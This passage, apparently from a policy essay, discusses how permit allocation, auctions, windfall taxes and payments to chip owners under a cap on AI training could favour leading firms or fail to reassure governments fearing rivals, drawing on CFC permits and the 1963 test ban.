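Generous terms can protect the companies that are already ahead. If each developer's share of a phased cap depended on its past training, as American CFC permits depended on past production, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would get most of the permits. They would benefit further if they could keep selling existing models while nobody could train a better one. A government could auction the permits or tax the extra profit, but it would then lose some of the industry's support.

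Compensation is least useful when governments themselves want to keep building. Paying Amazon for idle chips won't reassure the US government if it fears that China will train models in secret. The American generals who accepted the 1963 test ban wanted continued weapons research and better monitoring, which addressed their fear of falling behind. Sharing today's models might win over countries with little chance of leading in AI. But a government that believes the next model will give it a military advantage could refuse a limit even if it could afford to compensate every chip owner.
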